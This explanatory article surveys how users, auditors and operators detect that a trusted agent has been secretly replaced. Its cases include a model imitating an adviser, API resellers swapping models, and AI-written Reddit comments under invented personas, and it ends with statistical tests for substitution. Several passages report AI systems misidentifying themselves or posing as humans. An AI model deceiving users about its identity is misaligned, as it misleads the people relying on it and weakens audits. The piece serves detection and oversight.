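# Detecting that a trusted agent has been replaced: what people notice, what statistics can show, and how monitors are built

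## What it means for a trusted agent to be replaced unannounced

Many people rely on an agent they never see, such as an adviser on a messaging app or a language model that answers over the internet. They trust it because of how it has behaved so far. Whoever runs the interface can replace the agent without telling anyone, so detecting the change means inferring it from the outputs. The methods for doing this come from statistics, research on machines that learn by imitation and, more recently, audits of commercial AI services.

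Suppose a client has exchanged messages with a financial adviser for three years. She asks about savings, pensions and fees, and gets about twenty replies a month, mostly short and often ending with a question. Then, without telling her, the firm starts using a language model trained on the adviser's old messages to answer under the adviser's name. The app looks the same, so she can detect the change only from the replies.

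The adviser, or demonstrator, is the person or system whose behaviour the user came to trust and the substitute is meant to reproduce. The substitute is the agent that now answers in the demonstrator's place, whether another person, a model, or the same model with altered settings. Here, "hidden demonstrator" means a demonstrator whom the user cannot see behind the interface, though it is not an established term.

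The term "demonstrator" comes from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn to act from examples of someone else acting. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) treats both demonstrator and imitator as policies, which are rules that give each possible action a probability based on everything that has happened so far. Its toy example is close to the adviser's case. A travel agency employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by deciding four yes-or-no features, such as whether the place should have a Michelin star, and a program gradually takes over the choosing. Each client wants the features to come up with certain probabilities. Whoever makes her recommendations, she quits once they are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the one she wants.

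*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems built to imitate people, would call the adviser the "target", the client the "interactor" and the firm the "operator". It also sorts replacements by purpose. A system may relieve the target of harmful work, stand in for her when she is busy, or displace her to save money. The purpose tends to determine whether the adviser knows about the model, but it does not determine whether the client knows.

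### Four kinds of replacement

**An AI may replace a person**, as in the adviser's case. Olteanu and colleagues separate form, the way someone says a thing, from content, what she says, and a system may copy one better than the other. They also point out that a fixed snapshot of a person goes out of date. The adviser would have read new tax rules and changed her mind about some funds, but a model trained on last year's messages would reflect neither. A copy that was good on the first day can therefore become less like her even if nobody changes it.

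**Replacing a robot's hidden operator with a learned controller.** Robotics researchers have long controlled robots by hand in front of people who think the robots are autonomous, a set-up they call "Wizard of Oz". In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues started with this set-up, using a robot that tutored 25 children through a game about food webs. A teacher chose or corrected the robot's actions on a tablet while a program learned from her choices. The program then ran the robot alone for another 25 children. The researchers compared five kinds of action and found no difference in timing between the program and the teacher, but the program used four of the five at clearly different frequencies. Each child met only one version, so the study can't show whether a child would have noticed the switch.

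Commercial robots have brought this arrangement to public attention. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes demonstrations in which robots seemed autonomous because their operators stood out of the crowd's sight. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO, a household robot from the company 1X, did none of its tasks autonomously in a test run with a newspaper reporter. 1X lets owners book a human expert to guide NEO through chores it has not learned, and this guidance also trains the robot. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, the owner has to admit the expert to each session, and rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while a person is controlling it. Without the lights, an owner would have to judge from the robot's movements whether software had taken over from the expert.

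A company that sells access to a language model can replace it with another under the same name. The customer pays for the named model, and the customer's program sends it text and receives text back through an application programming interface (API). *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, studies providers that send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies resellers that switch models in the middle of a conversation. Late turns cost the most because the customer's program resends the whole conversation with every message. In Tian's data, switching after the fourth of eight turns saved the reseller 52 to 61% of the bill.

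An operator can change an agent's behavior without changing the underlying model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's message, and a new one can suddenly make a chatty assistant curt. Changes to the sampling settings or the software that runs the model can also affect how the agent behaves.

Auditors and users can reasonably disagree about whether a new system prompt or sampling setting amounts to a replacement. *API-TAIL* counts such changes as legitimate variation, because the customer still gets the model she paid for, and its test is designed to ignore them. But a user who relied on the assistant's tone or caution has still lost something. For that reason, the definition of a substitute used here includes the same model with altered settings, so a finding of "replaced" does not imply fraud.

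### Why one odd answer proves little

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

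$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator or the customer chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the favourites and a high one spreads it out. Suppose that the model is about to name an investment and that only three tokens are in play: "bonds" with a score of 2, "cash" with 1 and "shares" with 0. At temperature 1 the model names shares 9% of the time. At 0.5 the figure falls to 1.6%, and at 2 it rises to 19%. Nobody has touched the model itself.

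A token's log probability is the logarithm of its probability, and some services return it with the text. The negative of this number measures how surprising the token is. For example, "shares" has a surprise of about 2.4 at temperature 1 and 4.1 at temperature 0.5, using natural logarithms. The log probability of a whole reply is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities.

Every possible reply to a given input has some probability, and together these probabilities make up the agent's output distribution. A human adviser has one too, though nobody can read it directly. If she is asked the same question on ten mornings, she will give ten somewhat different answers.

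A replacement changes the distribution of replies, but the client sees only individual draws from it. Suppose 1% of the genuine adviser's replies are out of character because she is tired or in a hurry. A client who reads 200 replies then has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of these even without a replacement. How much such a reply should raise the client's suspicion depends on how much more often a substitute would produce it. A single reply settles the matter only if the genuine adviser would never have given it. A client in Cohen and colleagues' example might demand a Michelin star every time, so a single restaurant without one would make her quit. Real agents seldom rule out a reply entirely. The formula above gives every token a probability above zero, although many services exclude the least likely tokens before the draw.

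### A changed agent and a changed question

An output distribution depends on both the agent and the input, so outputs can also change because the input has. For example, the adviser might answer questions about fees in 50 words and questions about pensions in 200. If the client asks about each equally often, the average reply is 125 words. If she then nears retirement and asks only about pensions, the average rises to 200. Anyone who tracked only the length of the replies would see a sharp break, even though the adviser is the same.

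A language model's input is the whole conversation so far, so it is easy to mistake a change in input for a change of model. Tian asked Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model from Google, for a random digit. In fresh conversations it answered 3 in 94% of cases, and at the end of a long conversation it answered 7 in 77%, although the final question was the same. A test based on Gemma's answers in fresh conversations, when applied to long ones, flagged the model as replaced every time, though it had not been.

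In the opposite case, the questions must stay fixed while the agent changes. Tian scripted the user's messages in advance so that no reply could influence the later questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the first four turns of a conversation, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the rest. Comparing Haiku's reply at the fifth turn with Sonnet's reply to the same history isolates the change of agent. Haiku still picks up some of the style of the earlier turns, which makes it harder to tell apart from Sonnet.

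The system prompt is hard to place on either side of this line. The model receives it as input, but the user neither writes it nor sees it, so to her it is part of the agent. The workable boundary separates what the user supplies, or can at least read, from what the operator controls behind the interface.

### What four observers can see

| Observer | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A single user | Her own questions and the replies, if she kept them | Other people's replies; the settings behind the interface |
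| A group of users | Many replies from many people, with dates | Any assurance that the members asked comparable things |
| An outside auditor | Replies to questions of the auditor's choosing, repeated at will | The replies that ordinary customers receive |
| The operator | The model's version, system prompt, settings and logs | Changes that a supplier made without notice |

A single user knows the trusted agent best but has the least data. Asking the model to identify itself gives her almost no useful evidence. Tian found that the DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and that a suitable system prompt made every substitute claim to be the model it had replaced.

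Users can pool what they have noticed, as users of commercial assistants have done when they complained of a sudden change. If thirty clients of the same firm all date a change to the same week, they have better evidence than one client with a hunch, unless something else that week, such as a market crash, changed what all thirty were asking.

An auditor can ask a model the same question a hundred times, which no client would do to a human adviser. How much the auditor learns depends on what is available for comparison. Tian distinguishes between auditors who have only answers from earlier, fresh conversations and auditors who can also send the suspect conversation to the genuine model through its official channel. The auditor in *API-TAIL* also receives only text from the service, without log probabilities, but has a copy of the advertised model and can use it to compute how surprising each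 reply is. There is no such copy of a human adviser, so her client, or an auditor working for the client, can only compare new messages with old ones.

The operator usually makes the change itself. The firm knows what day it connected the model, but it doesn't yet know whether its clients now get something different. A firm that rents its model from another company may be no better able to see changes there than its clients are to see changes at the firm. *API-TAIL* notes that providers choose temperatures, default system prompts and penalties on repeated words, usually without documenting them, and reports that one model's own developer applied such a penalty on its service.

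### False alarms, power and detection delay

Any observer's detection method can be judged by three quantities. The false alarm rate is how often the method signals a change when there has been none, as when a client accuses a firm of replacing an adviser who was only tired. Power is the probability that the method signals a change that has occurred. Detection delay is the time, or the number of outputs, between the change and the alarm.

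A test's power to detect a substitute and its false-alarm rate tend to rise together. A client who complains at the first odd sentence will catch a substitute early but also make many baseless complaints, while one who never complains will raise no false alarms and catch no substitutes. Power therefore means little unless the false-alarm rate is also reported. *API-TAIL* first requires that a test flag any honest provider at most 10% of the time, then compares power only among the tests that meet this limit.

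Power also depends on the amount of data and on how far the substitute's output distribution is from the advertised model's. In one setting with short replies, *API-TAIL* simulated a provider that answered a tenth of requests with a substitute. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the probability of detection was 0.33 with 200 requests and 0.62 with 400. When it was a model from a different developer, 200 requests were enough almost every time.

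In one detection method, the auditor sends the conversation to the genuine model several times and checks where the suspect reply ranks among the genuine ones. Tian shows that with four genuine replies and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of detecting a substitute from one reply is at most 25%, however crude the substitute is. A genuine reply would also rank last of five 20% of the time, so the auditor can flag only a quarter of last-place replies without exceeding the false-alarm rate. Reliable detection therefore requires combining evidence from several turns. After four turns, the method caught 81% of the substitutes in Tian's trials on two commercial models, with false alarms in 5.6% of sessions with the genuine model.

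The four observers differ most in how long they must wait for enough replies. If a method needs 60, the adviser's client waits three months. Thirty clients who pool their messages have 60 in three days. An auditor of a commercial model can collect 200 replies as fast as the service returns them and, according to *API-TAIL*, pays less than 16 cents for all 200.

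## Whether people notice a replacement by themselves

Experiments give little support for relying on users to notice a replacement, or for taking a lack of complaints to mean that nothing has changed. The adviser's client reads every reply, so she might notice a substitute long before there are enough replies for a statistical test. But people who have no warning often miss the replacement of someone they are talking to, and those who sense something odd tend to find an innocent explanation. A warning helps a great deal when the substitute is crude or sounds different. Against a current language model that answers in text, even people who know what they are looking for may do no better than chance.

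### Partners who change in mid-conversation

Simons and Levin (1998), in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, staged a replacement on the campus of Cornell University. An experimenter with a map stopped a pedestrian and asked the way to a nearby building. After 10 to 15 seconds, two other experimenters walked between them carrying a door. Behind it, the man with the map changed places with one of the carriers, who took out an identical map and went on asking for directions. The two men wore different clothes, differed in height by about 5 centimetres and had clearly different voices. Afterwards the replacement asked whether the pedestrian had noticed anything unusual when the door passed and, if the pedestrian didn't mention the change, whether they had noticed that he was a different person. Seven of the 15 pedestrians had noticed.

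All seven who noticed the change were students of about the experimenters' age, while those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people see members of their own group as individuals and everyone else as a type. To test this, the same two men dressed as construction workers and stopped 12 students. Only four reported the change. One student who missed it said she had seen the man only as a construction worker.

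A spontaneous report like this has no chance level, because someone who notices nothing has no reason to guess, but a direct question invites guessing. Three of the 12 students mentioned nothing unusual, then claimed to have noticed the change when the experimenter asked about it, but they couldn't describe any difference between the men. Simons and Levin did not count these three as having noticed.

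The samples are small and the same two men appeared throughout, so the rates may not hold for other pairs. The result still conflicts with what most people expect. When the researchers described the scene to a class of 50 psychology students, all of them claimed they would notice. An operator's confidence that users would notice a substitute therefore deserves little weight.

Simons and Ambinder (2005) reviewed this research and concluded that people often miss changes even to things they are paying attention to, though they more readily detect changes to important or distinctive things. To notice a change, a person must have stored the feature that differs and then compare the old version with the new. The adviser's client may remember every fund the adviser recommended without having registered how long the replies were or how often they ended with a question.

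A telephone call is closer to the client's situation because it hides faces and clothes. *Change deafness* (Jarrett, 2011) describes how Kimberly Fenn and her team interviewed people by phone, supposedly about their memories of smells. One woman asked the first three of twelve questions, then another took over unannounced. No participant remarked on it during the interview. Afterwards a supervisor asked increasingly specific questions, ending with whether the interviewer's voice had changed. One person in 16 had noticed the change in the first experiment and one in 24 in the second.

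The participants had still remembered something about the voices. When they heard one recording of an interviewer and one of a stranger, 74% picked out the interviewer, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They had not used what they remembered to check who was speaking. When a man replaced a woman, 11 of 12 participants noticed, so people can notice a large enough difference even when they aren't looking for it.

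Fenn's team argued that listeners assume the person on the line stays the same, which frees them to concentrate on the message. That assumption is sensible because people hardly ever change places mid-call, and the adviser's client has at least as good a reason to make it. A substitute that wrote to her in another language would probably startle her, as the man's voice startled Fenn's participants, but one that kept to the adviser's language, subject and politeness would be harder to notice, like the second woman.

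None of these people had met the original before the conversation began, so they had only seconds or minutes to learn anything about that person.

### Odd replies with innocent explanations

In a written conversation, the client has only the words to go on. The social psychologist Stanley Milgram devised a way to test whether people can tell from the words alone that someone else is supplying them. One person sits with the participant, wearing a hidden earpiece, and repeats whatever a second person says from another room. Milgram called this the "cyranoid" method, after the play in which Cyrano de Bergerac supplies another man with the words to woo a woman.

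*Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (Corti, 2015) describes a film in which Milgram did what a firm does when it changes the agent behind an interface. He first supplied the words himself, then had his assistants take over from one another every few minutes. The participant went on talking as if to a single person. Milgram made the film to support a grant application, and it shows a demonstration without a control group, so it gives no detection rate. He proposed a proper experiment on changing the source, but the US National Science Foundation turned down the application in 1979.

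Corti ran a controlled experiment on a simpler question, whether people notice that someone is speaking another person's words throughout a conversation. Forty adults each talked for ten minutes with a male student. He spoke freely with half of them, and with the other half he repeated the words of a woman in another room. Nobody in either group agreed afterwards that he had been repeating messages received by radio. When he was repeating her words, 17 of 20 agreed that he had spoken his own thoughts, compared with 19 of 20 when he spoke freely. The participants had never met him, so they could not have known whether he sounded like himself.

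In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) then replaced the hidden person with a chatbot and called the result an "echoborg". They told 41 adults to expect a ten-minute conversation with another participant and did not mention computers. The chatbots were Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose, which often failed to follow the conversation in ways that current language models do not. When the replies appeared as text on a screen, 14 of 21 people said in an interview afterwards that they thought they had talked to a computer. When a woman spoke the chatbots' replies face to face, only 3 of 20 did.

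The people who met the woman noticed that something was wrong, but they attributed it to her because she was the only visible source of the words. They rated their comfort at 3.4 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for those who read the replies on a screen, and 15 of the 20 suspected that she had been acting or following a script. Some guessed that the experiment was about talking to shy people, others that it was about autism or a speech impairment.

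A client who sees a familiar name at the top of the screen could make the same mistake. The client may assume that the adviser is busy if her replies turn curt, or that the firm's lawyers have told her to be careful if they turn vague. Such explanations are plausible because they are usually true, so finding one is a poor test of whether the adviser has been replaced.

People may even help a substitute go unnoticed by working to clear up misunderstandings with it. Corti and Gillespie (2016) had participants talk with the chatbot Cleverbot, either through a screen or through a person who spoke its words, and told only some of them where the words came from. Participants made the most effort to clear up misunderstandings when they faced a person and did not know the words came from a chatbot. A client who rephrases a question after a strange answer is making the same kind of effort, and she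 may well forget the strange answer if the next one makes sense.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of how language models could assist romance scams, tested a much more capable substitute over a longer period. For seven days, participants exchanged messages with two partners, a person and a language model, without knowing that one was a model. They trusted the model more and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. Some at times doubted that their partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. The model forgot one participant's name and sometimes introduced itself again, but it recovered easily from such mistakes.

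When the researchers then revealed that one of the two partners was a language model, 20 of 22 participants identified it. Guessing would produce 20 or more correct answers only about once in 16,500 repetitions of the experiment. The participants had therefore already seen enough to tell the partners apart, but did not do so until they had a reason to. However, they could compare the model with a human partner and knew that exactly one of the two was a machine, while a client with one adviser has neither advantage.

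### Altered answers and artificial forum members

An operator can also keep the same model but change its instructions. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that works product recommendations into its answers. For example, someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a suggestion to track calories with a particular app. The researchers assigned each of 179 people to a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements. The participants did not know the experiment was about advertising.

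In *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), even when the chatbot's advertisements were labelled, half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed no advertising language. The advertisements made the chatbot 3 to 4% worse at many tasks, yet participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements higher than answers without advertisements. Once they learned of the practice, they called it manipulative and intrusive. An operator who watches only satisfaction scores could therefore see them rise after a change that users would object to if they knew about it.

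Each participant used only one chatbot, so the study measures whether people recognise advertising, not whether they notice when it starts. A regular user might notice if an assistant that had never named products began to do so. Tang and Shin advise users to watch for an unusual shift in tone or intent, but users can do this only if they remember the usual tone.

Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* describes a field experiment on r/changemyview, a forum on the discussion website Reddit where members try to change one another's opinions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts, although the forum's rules prohibited such comments. Comments from one account described a Hispanic wife and how her relatives had immigrated, all of which was invented.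 The moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over. They complained to the university, which replied that the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk.

The episode shows that undisclosed AI comments can continue for months on a well-moderated forum without its moderators discovering the operation behind them. It cannot show whether readers noticed during those four months. The researchers wanted to know whether the comments changed people's minds, so they did not measure how many readers suspected a machine, and a suspicious reader may have scrolled on without saying anything. The accounts also did not replace particular members whose earlier comments readers could have used for comparison.

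### What a lack of complaints shows

To complain about a replacement, a user has to notice that the replies have changed, attribute the change to a different agent and decide to tell someone. At each step, some people go no further. Some pedestrians in Simons and Levin's experiment noticed that they were talking to a new man but carried on giving him directions.

A small calculation shows how much an operator can learn from silence. Let $q$ be the probability that a client recognises the replacement and $r$ the probability that she complains once she has recognised it. If a firm replaces the adviser for $n$ clients, and they react independently of one another, the probability that it hears nothing is

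$$P(\text{no complaints} \mid \text{replaced}) = (1 - qr)^n$$

A lack of complaints is good evidence against a replacement only if clients would easily notice the change. Suppose the substitute is as hard to notice as the second woman on the telephone, so $q$ is 0.05, and a quarter of those who notice complain. If the firm replaces the adviser for all 30 of its clients, there is a 69% chance that it receives no complaints. An auditor who initially put the chance of a replacement at 10% should then lower it only to 7%, assuming that clients never complain without cause. If the substitute is instead as easy to notice as the man's voice, with $q$ at 11 in 12, the chance of no complaints falls to about 1 in 2,500.

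Having more users probably helps less than a simple calculation suggests. With 200 clients and the less noticeable substitute, the calculated chance that no one speaks up drops to 8%, but this assumes that the clients react independently. They are all reading replies from the same substitute, so if it imitates the adviser well enough to satisfy one client, it will probably satisfy most of the others.

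A large service also always gets some complaints, because people become suspicious without cause. When the man in Corti's experiment was speaking freely, 3 of 20 participants thought his responses were scripted, compared with 1 of 20 when he was repeating someone else's words. An operator therefore has to check whether complaints have risen above their usual level, which is a separate problem from whether any one user is right.

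### What a warning changes

Several of these experiments have a version in which the participants knew what to look for.

| Set-up | Without a warning | With a warning or a direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| A second woman takes over a telephone interview | 2 of 40 noticed | 9 of 12 noticed |
| A 2015-era chatbot answers on a screen | 14 of 21 suspected a computer | 21 of 21 picked out the human |
| A person speaks a 2015-era chatbot's replies | 3 of 20 suspected a computer | 18 of 20 picked out the human |

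The telephone experiments give the clearest comparison. When Fenn's team told the 12 participants beforehand that the interviewer's voice might change, nine noticed the change and six of those nine could say exactly when it happened, which shows that listeners could tell the voices apart.

In the chatbot comparisons, the warned and unwarned participants differed in two ways. Corti and Gillespie's judges knew that a machine was involved, and they also talked to a human and a chatbot at the same time and had to say which was which, so guessing would have made half of them right. The unwarned participants had only one partner and no reason to ask what it was.

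Even people who know that a speaker's words may come from a machine can be misled by seeing a person say them. In another of Corti and Gillespie's experiments, 58 participants knew that their partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or making up replies to imitate one. The words always came from the chatbot Cleverbot. Of the 30 participants who read them on a screen, 19 answered correctly, but only six of the 28 who heard them from a woman sitting opposite did, well below the 14 expected from guessing.

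An operator who wants help from users should therefore tell them that the agent may change and what kind of change to look for. It is unclear how long the benefit would last. Participants had to stay alert only for a ten-minute conversation or a dozen questions, but a client would have to do so for years, when almost every message would be genuine.

### People who judge whether they are talking to a machine

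In a Turing test, a judge questions a hidden partner in writing and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Unlike the unwarned participants, the judge knows that a machine may be answering, can ask anything, and has no other task.

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) examined how much asking the questions helps people tell humans from machines. They used 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test, half with people and half with machines. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The judges who had held the conversations were right 64.8% of the time, while 109 students who each read 50 of the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

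The students identified ELIZA 85% of the time, but they judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human in 78% of cases and actual humans to be human in only 58%. Some of the gap between judges and readers may exist because the original study recruited its judges through social media, while the readers were undergraduates. The finding still matters for anyone who oversees a service by reading its logs, because they cannot follow up on a doubtful answer as the user can.

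By 2026, asking the questions no longer guaranteed an advantage. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers expected the model to fail because it required Finnish and local knowledge. In 36 games, the judges' final decisions were correct 17 times, incorrect 16 times and undecided three times. Their judgements during the games were no better, with 37% correct, 39% incorrect and the rest undecided. With so few games, the judges' true accuracy when they did decide could lie anywhere between about a third and two thirds, so they may have had a small ability to identify the model that the test was too small to detect. The result is consistent with a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, cited in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026). According to its title, language models pass the standard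 version of the test, with a judge, a person and a machine.

People do better when they can hear the conversation, though this doesn't help a client who sees only text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time. This agrees with the telephone experiments, in which participants who were listening for a change of voice usually heard it.

Handing the job to another language model may not be reliable. Nine AI models that judged the same spoken dialogues were right only 45% of the time on average, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time. Several called most of the dialogues human. In Rathi and colleagues' study, GPT-4 judged 36% of the transcripts correctly and GPT-3.5 31%, both worse than guessing.

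A program trained for the task can do far better than people, because it can use statistical differences that they don't see. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* describes a study in which 1,916 people judged whether a person or a machine had produced responses to six tasks, such as writing an image caption or naming the main colour of a scene. On several of the tasks they did little better than guessing. In one, which involved responding to a word with an associated word, human judges identified the source correctly 47% of the time, while a simple program trained on labelled examples identified the machine's responses 91% of the time.

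All of these judges had to tell humans from machines in general, and none had a particular person's behaviour to compare. Telling humans from machines would not help the adviser's client notice that the firm had given her account to another human adviser, or help a customer notice that a supplier had replaced one language model with another. To detect these substitutions, a person has to know how the original behaves.

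### Cues, and people who know the original

Many of the students in Rathi and colleagues' study said they began by looking for formal writing and correct grammar as signs of a machine, and later looked for misplaced slang, excessive informality and inconsistent grammar. The students' accuracy rose slightly over the 50 transcripts, although nobody told them which answers were right. They were less accurate on longer transcripts, but these may have been harder cases, because the original judges could end a conversation early and probably did so when something had given the answer away.

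These cues depend on the model and its instructions. An operator can ask for shorter sentences, fewer commas or an occasional typing error, and a user who relies on polished writing to identify a machine will then be wrong. Judges in the romance-scam study noticed a more substantial cue, their partner's breadth of knowledge. They correctly found it suspicious, but then talked themselves out of the suspicion.

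Knowledge that two people share is harder to reproduce. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school pupils played a game in which AI doubles imitated members of their group. The pupils knew that there might be an impostor and whom it was imitating. They became more accurate over repeated games, even as the researchers made the doubles more personal, because they stopped concentrating on how a message was written and began to draw on what they knew about one another and their situation.

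The game involved both practice and familiarity, so it does not show how much either would achieve alone. *IMPersona* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of familiarity. It used participants' own text messages to build language models that imitated them, then had people who knew the participants chat with the imitations. Some conversation topics, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, called only for a style of writing, while others, such as a song that puts the person in a good mood, called for personal knowledge.

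According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), which summarises the study, the two best predictors of whether a judge would detect the imitation were how often the pair texted and how much the judge had used AI before. *IMPersona*'s questionnaire also asked how close the two were, on a scale from strangers to close family, so closeness seems to have mattered less than texting. This makes sense if people learn to recognise the behaviour they observe. A sister who mostly telephones, for example, may know a person well but have little idea how that person writes.

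It is less certain that experience with AI helps. Rathi and colleagues found no significant relation between their students' accuracy and how often they used chatbots or how much they knew about language models. The results may disagree because these students were reading strangers' conversations. Knowing how chatbots write may help most when the judge also knows how the person writes, because she can then tell which of the two a doubtful sentence resembles more. The students may also have been too similar in experience for a difference to show. Until someone tests this directly, an operator should not assume that users who work with AI every day will notice when a particular adviser has been replaced.

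### From strangers to an adviser of three years

One could object that experiments with strangers are irrelevant to the adviser's client, because people have almost nothing to compare when a stranger is replaced. Simons and Levin's pedestrians had known the man with the map for less than half a minute, while the client has read about 720 replies in three years.

The objection is right about the detection rates. Although 5% of Fenn's participants noticed a new interviewer, there is no good reason to expect the same rate among long-standing clients whose agent is replaced. The findings on frequent texters and on the pupils suggest that clients would do better, at least if the conversation touches on things that only the client and the original agent know.

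But a long relationship can also make a replacement harder to notice. After three years with the same adviser, a client has more reason to assume that the next reply comes from her. The client can also explain away odd replies more easily, knowing that the adviser is short with people in the last week of the tax year, or that she has been ill. And the old messages contain much of the history that the client would use to test a replacement, so even a moderately good model trained on them could name the client's children if they had come up in the chat.

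People in the experiments with strangers failed because they were not comparing. Many of Fenn's participants could recognise the interviewer's voice and still missed the change. The same reason applies to people who know each other, since knowing someone longer improves the memory a person could compare against but gives them no reason to compare. Most of the client's messages concern fees and transfers, which would neither arouse suspicion nor draw on shared history.

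To settle whether people notice a replacement by themselves, an experiment would take pairs of people with a long written relationship, replace one member of each pair without warning, and wait to see whether the other noticed. The game in *Who are you?* (2026) has some of these features. It compares an AI imitation of a man with a human impersonator who knows him well, and the researchers concealed the AI's part until the game was over. But the players knew that somebody might be impersonating him, so they were on the alert, unlike a client. In the experiments that came closest to a client's lack of warning, the participants had only just met their partners.

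Reports from users are therefore worth collecting, but an operator or overseer cannot rely on them alone. They are more useful if users know that a replacement is possible, can look back at old replies and have somewhere to report their doubts. Unlike an outside auditor, a suspicious client can ask about something that never appeared in the messages, such as what the adviser said when they last met in person. A substitute trained only on the chat would have to guess or avoid the question. Customers of a commercial language model usually have no such question to ask, because their whole interaction with it is in the text.

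## How many outputs it takes to tell two agents apart

The number of outputs it takes to detect a replacement depends mainly on how differently the two agents behave. A few replies are enough if the agents differ a lot, but if they differ only slightly, even a perfect detector may need years of correspondence. This limit comes from probability theory and applies to any person or program that judges from the outputs alone.

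To illustrate the calculations with a single habit, suppose the adviser ends 30% of her messages with a question and the substitute ends 45% that way. Assume for now that the client knows both percentages, considers only this habit, and can treat the messages as independent.

### The best guess from one message

The total variation distance between two agents is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outputs. If $P$ is the adviser's output distribution and $Q$ the substitute's, then

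$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A \,\lvert Q(A) - P(A)\rvert$$

where $A$ can be any set of possible outputs. The distance is 0 for identical agents and 1 for agents that never give the same output. Here there are only two outputs to consider, a question at the end or none, and the distance is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15.

Now suppose a fair coin decides who writes a message and the client has to guess. She chooses a set $A$ of outputs that she will attribute to the substitute. When the substitute wrote the message, she is right with probability $Q(A)$, and when the adviser wrote it, with probability $1 - P(A)$. Her accuracy is therefore

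$$\tfrac12 Q(A) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr) = \tfrac12\bigl(1 + Q(A) - P(A)\bigr) \le \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}$$

She reaches the maximum by putting into $A$ every output that the substitute gives more often than the adviser does. In the example, the best rule based on this habit is to guess "substitute" when the message ends with a question and "adviser" otherwise, which is right ½ × 0.45 + ½ × 0.70 = 57.5% of the time.

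The same result, known as Le Cam's lemma, also limits the two kinds of error. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed substitutes add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance. Power can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most that distance. If the distance is 0.15, a client who accepts 5% false alarms can't have more than 20% power from one message. She has less if she checks only whether the message ends with a question. The adviser ends 30% of her messages that way, so to keep false alarms at 5%, the client could flag only one in six of them at random, and she would catch the substitute 7.5% of the time.

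Assuming even odds also favors the client. If she starts with a 10% suspicion of a replacement, one question raises it only to 14%. Her most accurate policy is then to answer "adviser" whatever the message looks like. She would be right 90% of the time but would never catch a substitute.

The 57.5% limit applies to a client who looks only at how messages end. A client who also considers vocabulary, length and content can tell the agents apart at least as well, because the distance between the two agents' whole messages can't be smaller than the distance between their endings.

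### How evidence adds up over many messages

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an output favours one agent over the other. It is the probability that the substitute would give the output, divided by the probability that the adviser would. A message that ends with a question has a ratio of 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5, and any other message has a ratio of 0.55 / 0.70 = 0.786.

If the messages are independent, the client multiplies their likelihood ratios. If six of ten messages end with a question, the combined ratio is 1.5⁶ × 0.786⁴ = 4.3. The client then multiplies the initial odds by this number to get the new odds, so a 10% suspicion (odds of 1 to 9) rises to about 33%. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, at a given false-alarm rate, no test has more power than one that raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold.

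It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. Each question adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the total and each message without one subtracts 0.241. The KL divergence of the substitute from the adviser is the average amount that a message adds when the substitute is writing:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} = 0.45 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.30} + 0.55 \ln\frac{0.55}{0.70} = 0.182 - 0.133 \approx 0.050$$

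The evidence is measured in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the adviser is still writing, the average message moves the total the other way by 0.30 ln(0.30/0.45) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.55) = 0.047 nats. The averages in the two directions generally differ, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Blahut, in *Hypothesis Testing and Information Theory*, calls it "discrimination", Solomon Kullback's name for it, and uses it to work out how quickly the errors of the best tests shrink as observations accumulate.

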